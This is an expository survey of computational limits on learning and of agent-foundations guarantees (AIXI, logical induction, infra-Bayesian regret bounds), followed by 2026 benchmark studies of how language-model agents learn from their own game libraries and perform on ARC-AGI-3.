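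The result assumes that nobody can break RSA quickly, which is widely believed but unproven. It is also a worst-case result, ruling out a fast method that learns every Boolean formula from every source of examples, but most formulas that an agent has to learn are probably not codes. Eve has enough information to find the private exponent if she has unlimited time, so she is limited by computation rather than by a lack of examples.

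An agent can often choose what to try instead of waiting for examples, but this does not always make learning feasible. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov let the learner pick any input and ask for the correct answer, which amounts to letting Eve have Alice decode messages of Eve's choice. They use a stronger form of encryption that remains secure even then, and show that Boolean formulas are still infeasible to learn if standard problems in number theory are hard.

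A limit on what an agent can do does imply a limit on what it can learn. Kearns and Valiant cite Robert Schapire's 1989 result that if no computer can apply the rules of some class in polynomial time, no computer can learn that class in polynomial time either. Roughly, the learner may not have time to write down a good rule. So an agent must be able to carry out a kind of rule to learn it, but that ability is not enough.

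### A wider choice of answers

In these results the learner may state its rule in any form it can apply quickly. Restricting the form leaves the learner with fewer rules it can represent, which is comparable to giving an agent a smaller policy class. In the button game a smaller class left the agent with less to learn, but *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) shows that a restriction can also make learning infeasible.

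Pitt and Valiant consider formulas that join a few terms with "or", where each term joins variables or their negations with "and". A robot's three-term rule for entering a room might be "the door is open and the light is on, or someone has called and the robot has a key, or there is an alarm". They prove that no polynomial-time method can learn all three-term formulas if its answer must also be a three-term formula, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for a large family of problems called NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

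Pitt and Valiant prove this by turning a scheduling problem into a learning problem. The scheduling problem is to fit a college's exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. This is the same as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ, which is one of the hardest problems in NP. The learning problem has one variable for each exam. Each exam gives a positive example, in which its variable is 0 and the rest are 1. Each pair of exams that share a student gives a negative example, in which those two variables are 0 and the rest are 1.

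With four exams, suppose that 1, 2 and 3 all conflict with one another, and 3 also conflicts with 4. A valid timetable puts 1 and 4 in the first slot, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. For each slot, one writes a term that contains the variables of all exams outside that slot:

$$(x_2 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_4).$$

The positive example for exam 1 is 0111, which satisfies the first term. The negative example for exams 1 and 2 is 0011, which satisfies none. In general, every valid timetable gives a three-term formula that fits all the examples, and any such formula can be converted back into a valid timetable. If the learner's permitted error is smaller than the share of a single example, the learner has to fit them all. A fast learner could therefore be used to schedule exams quickly. The result also holds for formulas with only two terms,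 and four-term formulas remain infeasible to learn even if the learner's answer may have five terms.

The problem becomes manageable if the learner may answer in a different form, as a list of clauses that must all be true, each joining at most three variables or their negations with "or". One can rewrite any three-term formula in this form by making a clause from each possible choice of one variable or negation per term. The formula above gives clauses such as $(x_2 \vee x_3 \vee x_4)$. The learner starts with all possible clauses, about 1.3 million for 100 variables, and crosses out each one that a positive example makes false. It never has to search for a combination of terms. The final list will usually not correspond to any three-term formula, so the list doesn't solve the college's problem.

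Letting the learner choose from the wider class, lists of clauses, saves a great deal of computation but may require far more data. Specifying one three-term formula on 100 variables takes at most 476 bits, while specifying one list of clauses takes about 1.3 million. A standard guarantee requires a number of examples roughly proportional to these figures. Which class is easier to learn therefore depends on whether the agent is short of computing time or experience.

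### Learning for the questions one has to answer

In one common design, an agent first learns a formula that describes its world, then reasons from the formula to answer questions. Either step can be infeasible. *Learning to Reason* (Khardon and Roth, 1994) treats the two steps as one task and judges the agent only by its answers. It gives an algorithm for a class of worlds where no efficient method can answer the questions from a formula, and another for a class that nobody knew how to learn in the usual sense.

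An example shows why the combined task can be easier. Suppose a delivery robot describes its building by 100 yes-or-no facts and has to answer whether the ramp is always clear when the lift is out of order. If it has a formula for the building, it must find out whether any of up to $2^{100}$ situations fits the formula and is an exception, with the lift out of order and the ramp not clear. If it has a record of 1,000 randomly chosen situations, it can check them one by one. If 1% of all situations are exceptions, the chance that none of them is in the record is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The robot can still miss much rarer exceptions.

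Difficulty in reasoning from a formula therefore doesn't imply that the agent can't answer the questions. What it can do depends on the form in which it holds its knowledge, and learning for a particular task can produce a more convenient form than a general description. The agent need not do this learning itself. A developer could collect the situations and copy them into the agent, but would have to know what sort of questions it will face.

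*Learning to Reason with a Restricted View* (1999) studies an agent that sees only some of the facts in each situation. It finds a tradeoff between how much the agent can learn, how much help it gets from its sources of information, and how wide a range of questions it is sure to answer correctly. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First Order Logic* extends the approach to statements about objects and their relations. It covers only part of first-order logic because no algorithm can answer every question in the full logic.

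### How the results bear on the three views

An agent with unlimited memory and computing time would face none of the obstacles that Raz, Kearns and Valiant, Pitt and Valiant, and Khardon and Roth describe. This favours the view that finite computation causes both limits, although such an agent can still fail to learn. Legg's bound would still apply, because it depends on the length of the program.

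None of the results particularly supports the view that acting and learning are two directions of one information flow. The theorems concern the difference between an agent that has learned to predict the lamp and one that just repeats the lamp's previous state. Information-theoretic plasticity does not capture that difference, as with the agent that copied coin flips.

| Result | What follows | What does not follow | View it supports |
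|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself | That a short program can't learn some very complex sequences | Finite computation, if program length counts as a resource |
| Raz | With too little memory, learning a parity takes exponentially many examples | That the agent could not use the answer if someone supplied it | Finite computation as the cause; separation between following a rule and learning it |
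| Kearns and Valiant | If standard codes are secure, no fast method learns all Boolean formulas | That a particular formula is hard to learn, or that the examples contain too little information | Separation in one direction, with finite computation as the cause |
| Pitt and Valiant | Restricting the form of the answer can make learning infeasible, unless NP problems have fast randomized solutions | That a wider choice always helps, since it may require more examples | Finite computation; evidence against complete separation |
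| Khardon and Roth | An agent that learns for certain questions can answer them where reasoning from a formula is infeasible | That it can answer every question about its world | Finite computation; evidence against treating learning and acting as independent stages |

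## What can be proved about agents under each limit

The theorems on parities, codes and exam timetables mostly show what a limited learner cannot do. Researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of rational agency, look for positive guarantees, and they began with agents that have no computational limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field, uses the history of chess to defend this order. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 47 years later, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the machine had to do. If nobody can write a program that solves a problem with unlimited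 computing power, nobody can write one that solves it with less.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways such an analysis can depart from reality. It may need more computing power than any physical machine could have, or it may assume an unrealistic setting, such as a world that cannot damage the agent's hardware. Perfect play in a real chess game has only the first problem, while the game with 1,024 buttons has only the second, since it takes hardly any computation. He also warns that a convenient assumption can remove the difficulty under study. For example, an analysis of how an agent could trust a successor it designs might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The agent would then have to be larger than the successor, so the analysis wouldn't cover a more capable successor.

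### AIXI

The best-known unlimited agent is AIXI, which Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, built from Solomonoff's ideal predictor. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible environment. Let $a$ stand for actions and $e$ for percepts, each of which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. If $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits, AIXI's prior is the mixture

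$$\xi(e_{1:k}\mid a_{1:k})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum. If only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5, AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 80%. It then chooses the action

$$a_k=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{k:m}\mid\text{history},a_{k:m}),$$

where $m$ is the last step of its life. In other words, it considers every possible future, averages over what it might perceive, and assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step.

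Hutter proved that this mixture predicts well. The expected squared differences between its predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all steps, total less than $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the true environment $\mu$. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the total stays below about 693 plus the constant, however long AIXI runs. The bound covers only the history that actually occurs, not those that other actions would have led to. Hutter pointed this out, but he still expected AIXI to be optimal in any computable environment. He thought a long enough horizon or a general enough prior would remove most of the difficulty of deciding when to explore.

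### The cost of a time limit

No computer can run AIXI. A program could output guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's next action, but it could never confirm that they had settled. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, described in detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It searches only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward if that program keeps choosing the actions.

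AIXItl first searches all strings of $l_P$ bits for proofs that a program never overestimates. It keeps only the programs with such a proof, runs all of them in each cycle, and takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could control every action by outputting an enormous estimate.

AIXItl's estimate is therefore guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof. The set-up takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of $2^l t$. Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, the length of about 12 letters of text, and $t$ is a million steps, which a fast processor completes in a millisecond. Running $2^{100}$ such programs one after another takes about $4\times10^{19}$ years per action. Because $2^l$ is a constant once $l$ is fixed, a guarantee that ignores constant factors, as asymptotic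 bounded optimality does, can ignore a factor this large. AIXItl is itself a short program and, like Legg's short predictor, compensates for its shortness with a long running time.

The comparison also uses the programs' estimates rather than the rewards they earn. A program that chooses excellent actions but cannot justify a high estimate therefore ranks below one that chooses worse actions but can prove a higher estimate. Because the estimates are based on AIXI's prior, a fault in that prior also affects AIXItl.

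### A prior that prevents exploration

The formula for AIXI leaves one choice open, the programming language used to measure program length. This choice matters little for Solomonoff's predictor, because switching languages changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can matter enormously for AIXI.

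Their construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The *dogmatic prior* is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight. But while the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and $\nu$ keeps its share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Any other action then has an expected reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever $\xi$ gives $\pi$ an expected reward above $\varepsilon$.

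Suppose the left of two levers always gives a reward of 0.3 and the right always gives 1. Let $\pi$ be "always pull the left lever" and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. AIXI keeps assigning about 91% probability to the hypothesis that pulling the right lever will end all reward, so it values that lever at no more than 0.09. It therefore always pulls the left lever and loses 0.7 per step. Its policy class includes every policy, so the whole loss is estimation error.

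AIXI still learns something in this case. Leike and Hutter note that its predictions of the rewards from its own policy become accurate. It learns all about the left lever but nothing about the right one, because its beliefs lead it to avoid the experience it would need. More computation would not help, since AIXI already computes the exact best response to its beliefs.

To exclude priors that nobody would choose, one could require the programming language to be easy to translate into ordinary ones and back. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the ordinary language. The requirement may not exclude the dogmatic prior either. In the lever example, translation takes 4 bits in one direction. In the other, it takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary language, $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$, which may be few because "always pull the left lever" is a very simple policy.

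Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable environment. To achieve this, it has to try actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where all policies yield equally little reward, because the standard compares the agent with the best it can do from its current situation.

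### Competitors with limited computation

AIXI knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but an agent with limited computation can be unsure of facts it could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of π. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, a standard for assigning probabilities to such facts. They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner posts these prices every day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

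The reasoner faces traders, strategies that compute their trades for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, where the possible outcomes are the truth values that the proofs so far leave open. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run one, though their algorithm is far too slow to be practical. If no fast strategy can predict better than chance which distant digits of π are sevens, the prices of statements that those digits are sevens must tend to 10 cents, since a trader could otherwise keep making money on them.

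If a fast program can write out a list of theorems, an inductor's price for the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to a dollar, even if the proof would take far longer than $n$ days. The inductor therefore comes to assign such theorems a probability near 1 before anyone proves them. However, the theory doesn't bound how many days this takes. An inductor still meets the definition if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so its prices could be arbitrary for the first billion days.

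No computable bound on how fast prices approach their limits can cover every statement if the statements include ordinary arithmetic. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. With such a bound, a program could calculate these limits to any accuracy. It could then go through all the statements of arithmetic and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted statements above zero. The accepted statements would form a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, which Gödel and Rosser showed no program can produce.

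In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory for choices, which they call *bounded inductive rationality*. An agent faces one decision after another. Each time it picks an option and states the reward it expects. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward, and the theory considers all hypotheses that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. The agent must meet two conditions:

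- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly take either 40 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if some distant digit of π is even. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts an average payoff of at least 49 cents will pass its tests, so the agent can't keep taking the 40 cents. This holds even if the agent can't compute the digits.

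An agent can meet the conditions by adding hypotheses to its pool gradually, so it needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses do. But both conditions apply only in the limit, and the tests may become increasingly rare. As with logical induction, the first billion decisions could all be bad. The conditions also compare the agent only with promises about the decisions it actually faces, so an agent whose first choice ruins all its later options can still be rational in this sense.

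### Regret bounds as a test of agents

Vanessa Kosoy leads the *learning-theoretic agenda*, a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She starts from AIXI but objects that it is optimal only on average over its prior, which does not show how well it does in any particular environment. She asks instead for a regret bound that holds in every environment of a stated class.

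In this work, a reward $t$ steps away usually counts for $\gamma^t$ times its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.999$, the agent's effective horizon is roughly 1,000 steps. A class of environments is *learnable* if there are policies whose average regret per step tends to zero in each environment of the class as $\gamma$ tends to 1. The horizon lengthens in this limit, which gives the agent more time to explore.

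This definition helps explain the dogmatic prior. An agent that maximizes expected reward will learn any learnable class that one can list, as long as its prior gives every environment in the class a positive probability. This is because the agent's regret in an environment with prior probability $w$ is at most its average regret over the class divided by $w$. In a class of levers with unknown payoffs, a bias against the right lever therefore only delays learning, although giving the true environment a probability of one in a million makes the bound a million times weaker. The class of all computable environments is unlearnable because it contains irreversible mistakes, and the dogmatic prior works by making the agent expect one if it explores.

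Even without irreversible mistakes, learning can be slow in a simple world. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent enters a 20-digit binary password, and a wrong entry returns the agent to the start. The password takes 20 bits to describe, and every state is at most a few dozen key presses from any other. But the agent has to try about 524,000 passwords on average, or about 10.5 million key presses. So no regret bound can grow only polynomially with an environment's complexity and the distance between its states. Kosoy suggests that a better bound would treat the password as random information, which the agent can only guess, and require the agent to learn the regular part of the environment.

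Most theorems rule out irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. This is false in the real world, where an agent can be destroyed. Kosoy lists two problems that arise without the assumption. The best policy becomes intractable to compute, even when there are only a few candidate environments and all are small and deterministic, and it is no longer clear what should count as learning. People manage partly by using a model of the world to predict dangers, and by first testing the model where mistakes do little harm. Kosoy has proposed a similar approach, in which an agent takes only actions it knows are safe and gradually discovers more of them. But she expects an agent with a rich prior to identify safe actions only approximately.

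### An agent smaller than its world

Regret bounds usually also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent can't count on this, because it must be able to simulate any hypothesis it uses and find a good policy for it, but the world contains other agents and machines at least as complex as the agent. If Alice and Bob each simulate the other, neither simulation ends. Even AIXI has this problem. It is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

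An agent can satisfy an excellent regret bound and still fail badly outside the class of environments it considers. Suppose action X incurs no loss, action Y incurs a loss of 1, and the agent considers only environments in which each observation is an independent random draw whose odds depend at most on the current action. The agent plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and after the first exception it plays X forever. In any environment in the class, the odds are the same whenever the agent plays Y, so the alternation soon breaks and the expected total loss is at most about 2.2. In an environment that really alternates, the agent plays Y forever and loses 1 at every step, even though the pattern is very simple.

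Some unlimited learners do better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's predictor learns that every second symbol is 0, even if the symbols in between follow no computable pattern. They left open whether it would also learn the pattern if every second symbol were 0 with a probability of 80% instead of always.

Kosoy's response is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can be a *law* that states some regularities of the environment and leaves the rest open. The agent prepares for the worst environment that the law allows, as if an opponent who knew its policy chose everything the law leaves open. Suppose a law states that after action X, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31%, and that after action Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 brings a loss of 10 and the others bring none, the agent prefers X, whose expected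 loss is at most 3.1. The expected loss from Y can reach 10, because the opponent may give observations 2 and 3 equal probabilities of zero, which makes observation 1 certain.

If $\Theta$ is the set of environments that a law allows and $L_e(\pi)$ is the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, the regret under the law is

$$R(\pi,\Theta)=\max_{e\in\Theta}L_e(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}\max_{e\in\Theta}L_e(\pi').$$

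An agent with low regret of this kind does nearly as well as the best guarantee the law permits, in any environment that obeys the law, even one it could never describe. Kosoy proved that agents can learn large classes of such laws, again provided that they can recover from mistakes. This standard is weaker than ordinary regret, because the best guarantee under a law may be much worse than what the best policy would achieve in the actual environment.

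### What the bounds leave open

One critic, who studied the theory during a research scholarship, concluded that its current guarantees are fairly weak, though better than the classical ones. The policy that fails when observations alternate shows why. Suppose again that Y adds 1 more to the loss than X does, and that every observation of 1 now adds 10. In the alternating world the agent loses 6 per step and could have lost 5. But an opponent with enough control to make the observations alternate could have made all of them 1, for a loss of 10 per step. The regret formula uses only the worst case, so the policy meets the guarantee under every law that treats each step alike.

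A more detailed law can rule out such a failure. Suppose the world produces a 1 at every position not divisible by a square number above 1, and a 0 elsewhere, and that the agent's policy is to play Y as long as it sees this pattern. About 60.8% of the observations are then 1. Consider the law "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, and the others may be anything". An opponent bound by this law can make at most two thirds of the observations 1, which gives the agent a loss of about 6.67 per step. If the opponent produces the exact pattern, the agent loses 7.08 per step, 6.08 from the observations and 1 from playing Y. The policy now has a regret of about 0.41 per step and fails the test. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the agent's laws fit the world, and nobody has shown that a small agent's laws would fit the real world closely enough.

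The critic illustrates the worry with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day several good things happen that no law in its class explains. An opponent would not have allowed them, so none of the agent's worst-case reasoning holds any longer, and the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

Kosoy concedes that the bound does not rule this out. She replies that a natural algorithm with such a bound would choose a hypothesis that fits its observations and follow the best policy for that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. She adds that under a rich enough prior, touching the stove always has some chance of doing good, so any agent has to keep exploring a little. The critic answers that this agent had finished exploring the stove and lost its guarantee because of unrelated events.

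Kosoy's reply gives a reason to expect sensible behaviour from particular algorithms, but it does not strengthen the theorem. She looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the stove case. She dropped her first attempt because two laws can both be true of the same world even when no single policy is optimal for both.

### A limit on the environment

A limit on computation can also help the learner if it applies to the process that produces the data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives items one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and then sees the correct label. The items may depend on one another in any way. The labels come from a fixed rule in a known class, and the learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in the class.

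The *VC dimension* $d$ of the class measures its size. It is the largest number of items that the class's rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above $\theta$" have a VC dimension of 1. They are easy to learn from independent random numbers, but not from arbitrary ones. If every item is the midpoint of the interval in which $\theta$ could still lie, the earlier labels don't help the learner predict the next one, and it can be wrong half the time forever. But the source needs one more binary digit of $\theta$ at every step to produce such items, and a short program can do this only if $\theta$ has a short description.

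Voitovych and colleagues turn this kind of limit into a guarantee. Suppose a program of $K$ bits generates the first $T$ items in at most $p(T)$ steps. The learner does not know the program, but it knows the time bound. It builds a universal simulator, which gives every sequence of items at least about $2^{-(K+2\log_2 K)}$ times its true probability. From this simulator it draws sample items, lists all the ways that rules in the class could label them, and trains one predictor for each labelling. It then follows the predictors at random according to their weights, and lowers the weight of each one that makes a mistake. Up to a constant factor, its expected regret is at most

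$$d\log_2 T+d\,2^{K+2\log_2 K},$$

and its running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$.

For $d=1$ and $K=20$, the second term is about 420 million mistakes, so the guarantee is useful only over a very long run. The same paper gives another algorithm whose regret is about $d\log_2 T+dK$, or about 60 mistakes over a trillion items, again up to a constant factor. This algorithm needs far less experience than the faster one, but its running time is exponential in $T$.

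The learner also needs a routine that finds a rule in the class to fit any set of labelled items, and Pitt and Valiant's timetable problem shows that such a routine can be infeasible. The true rule must also belong to the class. Voitovych and colleagues show that without this assumption, a learner that can only draw complete sequences from its simulator may keep making avoidable mistakes at a constant rate, even with threshold rules and an exact simulator. A simulator that can continue a sequence from any given beginning solves this problem, but if standard codes are secure, no fast program can do this for the universal simulator.

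The result also applies only to prediction. The learner's guesses do not affect which items come next, so it does not need to explore and cannot make an irreversible mistake. Extending the guarantee to an agent would require dealing with both exploration and irreversible mistakes.

### The guarantees side by side

The theories limit computation in different places. AIXItl limits the programs it chooses from but needs far more time than any of them. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality limit the competitors' computation, and Voitovych and colleagues limit the computation of the data source.

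| Guarantee | Compared with | Rate | Main assumptions | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The best policy on average over its prior | A bound on total prediction error, none on lost reward | A computable environment | No computer can run it |
| AIXItl | Programs of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle that have a short enough proof | Holds from the first cycle, but for estimated reward only | AIXI's prior | About $2^l t$ per cycle, after a set-up of about $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ |
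| Logical induction | Traders that run in polynomial time | None | A process that keeps proving theorems | Computable but impractical |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The promises of time-limited hypotheses | None | An endless series of decisions | Slightly more than the hypotheses need |
| Ordinary regret bounds | The best policy for the true environment | Regret per step tends to zero, at a known rate for some classes | Realizability; mistakes are reversible | Depends on the class; maximizing expected reward exactly is usually intractable |
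| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | The best worst-case result under a true law | As for ordinary regret bounds | A law in the class is true; mistakes are reversible | As for ordinary regret bounds |
| Voitovych and colleagues | The best labelling rule in a class | $d\log_2 T+d\,2^{K+2\log_2 K}$ mistakes, up to a constant factor | A fixed rule from the class; a source with a known time bound; predictions don't affect the data | Polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$, given a routine that fits rules to data |

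## Whether tests can tell capability from learning ability

None of these guarantees applies directly to a large language model, so researchers have to test what such a model can do and how well it learns. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, a single score doesn't separate the two. One way to separate them is to test the agent repeatedly as it gains experience.

### Learning with fixed weights

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models whose weights never change. A model plays a round of training games, studies the records, and writes a library of Python programs, notes and instructions for later games. Every game starts with a fresh context, so the model keeps only what it saved in the library. Singh and colleagues call each version of the library a checkpoint. In the board games, they score each checkpoint on separate games whose records and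 results the model never sees.

In the harder of two chess conditions, the model plays 16 training games per checkpoint against levels 1 to 8 of the chess program Stockfish, and a stronger setting of Stockfish then marks its mistakes. It also plays 12 unseen games against levels 3 to 8 and 12 against level 12. The score is the percentage of games won, with a draw counting as half a win. The experiment ends after 20 rounds of revision. Singh and colleagues use much the same procedure for Go on a 5×5 board and for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. They also run tests on NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the map, using ten new games per checkpoint and 40 rounds of revision.

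*Agent plasticity* is the gain in score on unseen games per unit of learning cost. Let $S_T$ be the score at checkpoint $T$, and $C_T$ the dollars spent up to then on training games and revisions. The simplest measure is

$$P=\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T}.$$

This number falls if the agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving. Singh and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the scores,

$$\hat S(C)=S_0+A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h+C_{50}^h},$$

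where $A$ is the total rise, $C_{50}$ is the cost at which the agent has made half of it, and $h$ sets the shape. If $C^*$ is the cost of the first checkpoint at which the curve has made 90% of its rise, their main measure is

$$P^{\text{sat}}=\frac{\hat S(C^*)-S_0}{C^*}.$$

Suppose agent X starts at 10 points and rises by 40, with half of that rise coming in the first $50. Agent Y starts at 30 and rises by 50, with half of that rise coming in the first $250. With $h=2$, each agent reaches 90% of its rise at three times its half-way cost. At that point X has gained 36 points for $150, or 240 points per $1,000, and Y has gained 45 points for $750, or 60 per $1,000. X gains four times as many points per dollar, but it ends at about 50 points while Y ends at about 80. Applying the simple formula to both agents after $750 would give X only 53 points per $1,000 and rank it below Y.

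### Cheap learners and strong players

The leading models differ in much the same way. The plasticity figures below come from a combined curve for chess, Go and Hex.

| Model | Hard chess, unseen games, at the start | Hard chess, average of last five checkpoints | Plasticity, points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0 | 36.9 | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |

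Fable 5 reached the highest final level on the combined curve, although Sol's plasticity was about five times Fable 5's. In hard chess, all three gained between 36 and 41 points, so the large differences in plasticity probably come mostly from what the gains cost. Claude Opus 4.8 had a plasticity of 14. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable improvement and received a zero. GPT-5.5 was still improving slowly when the experiment ended, so Singh and colleagues could not establish its plasticity.

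These results are good evidence that final capability and efficient learning do not always go together in real systems, but weaker evidence about how large the difference is. The costs are in dollars, so a provider can change its model's plasticity by changing its prices. If Fable 5's provider cut its prices to a fifth, the model's plasticity would rise from 57 to 285 without any change in how it learns. The choice of curve also affects the results, especially when the researchers have to extend it beyond the last checkpoint, to as much as three times the observed cost.

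The starting level also affects the measure. Singh and colleagues set plasticity to zero if the fitted 90% rise is below 10 percentage points. An agent that starts at 92% can gain only 8, so it would receive a zero however well it learns. Initial scores are also noisy, since 25% in hard chess means three points from 12 games.

The ranking changes with the task. In NetHack, Sol's average score fell from about 570 over the first three checkpoints to about 420 over the last five. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not in the board-game comparison, rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, the only reliable gain among the six models. Its plasticity was about 62 points per $1,000, but this can't be compared with the board-game figures because it uses a rescaled NetHack score. Each model had only one run, and some runs used earlier versions of the surrounding software. Results also varied within the board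 games, where Opus 4.8 got worse at Go and much better at Hex. Singh and colleagues therefore treat plasticity as a property of an agent under a particular procedure, and recommend publishing the whole learning curve alongside the plasticity figure.

### Lessons that an agent writes and ignores

A low plasticity score doesn't show what went wrong. Singh and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether the library contained anything relevant to each move and whether the player used it. In chess, Luna left relevant material unused on about 98% of the moves for which there was some. Sol, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 did so on only 2–6%, but 83–99% of their remaining mistakes occurred while they were using something relevant. The weaker learners may need to consult their libraries more, whereas the stronger ones may need better material or better judgment in applying it. However,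 Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the players, and these comparisons don't establish what caused the mistakes.

An agent can also record a lesson without changing its behaviour. From checkpoint 5 on, GPT-5.5's library contained rules against using a knight to capture a certain pawn when the opponent could recapture. But its program looked up prepared opening moves before it applied those rules, and at checkpoint 20 it still made the capture and lost the game. Luna's lessons made its play worse. Luna had been losing games by running out of its 64 permitted model calls, so it wrote itself an instruction to play the first legal move on the list. In one game, following that instruction lost a knight and later allowed checkmate.

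### Scoring the first encounter

In Singh and colleagues' tests, an agent has many rounds to learn one game, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests how an agent copes with a game it has never seen. The agent receives no instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about 500 members of the public played the games, and the score's human reference for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40 and an agent finishes after 80 actions, the agent has solved the level but learned it less efficiently than a typical successful player.

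When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%, according to a revised version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of neutral conditions, and 99.9% when it could also use memory features designed by its developer, OpenAI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still reported these scores in October.

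The two results come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games. A model receives a game as a series of separate requests. Under the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

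| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its provider's memory features, Astra does nearly as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. Under the Standard harness, where it has only its notes, effort makes a large difference, though low effort gave a worse result than none. A plausible explanation is that Astra can work out the games either way, but with notes alone it often loses what it has worked out, and more reasoning partly makes up for the loss.

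An earlier model showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

### Memory outside the weights

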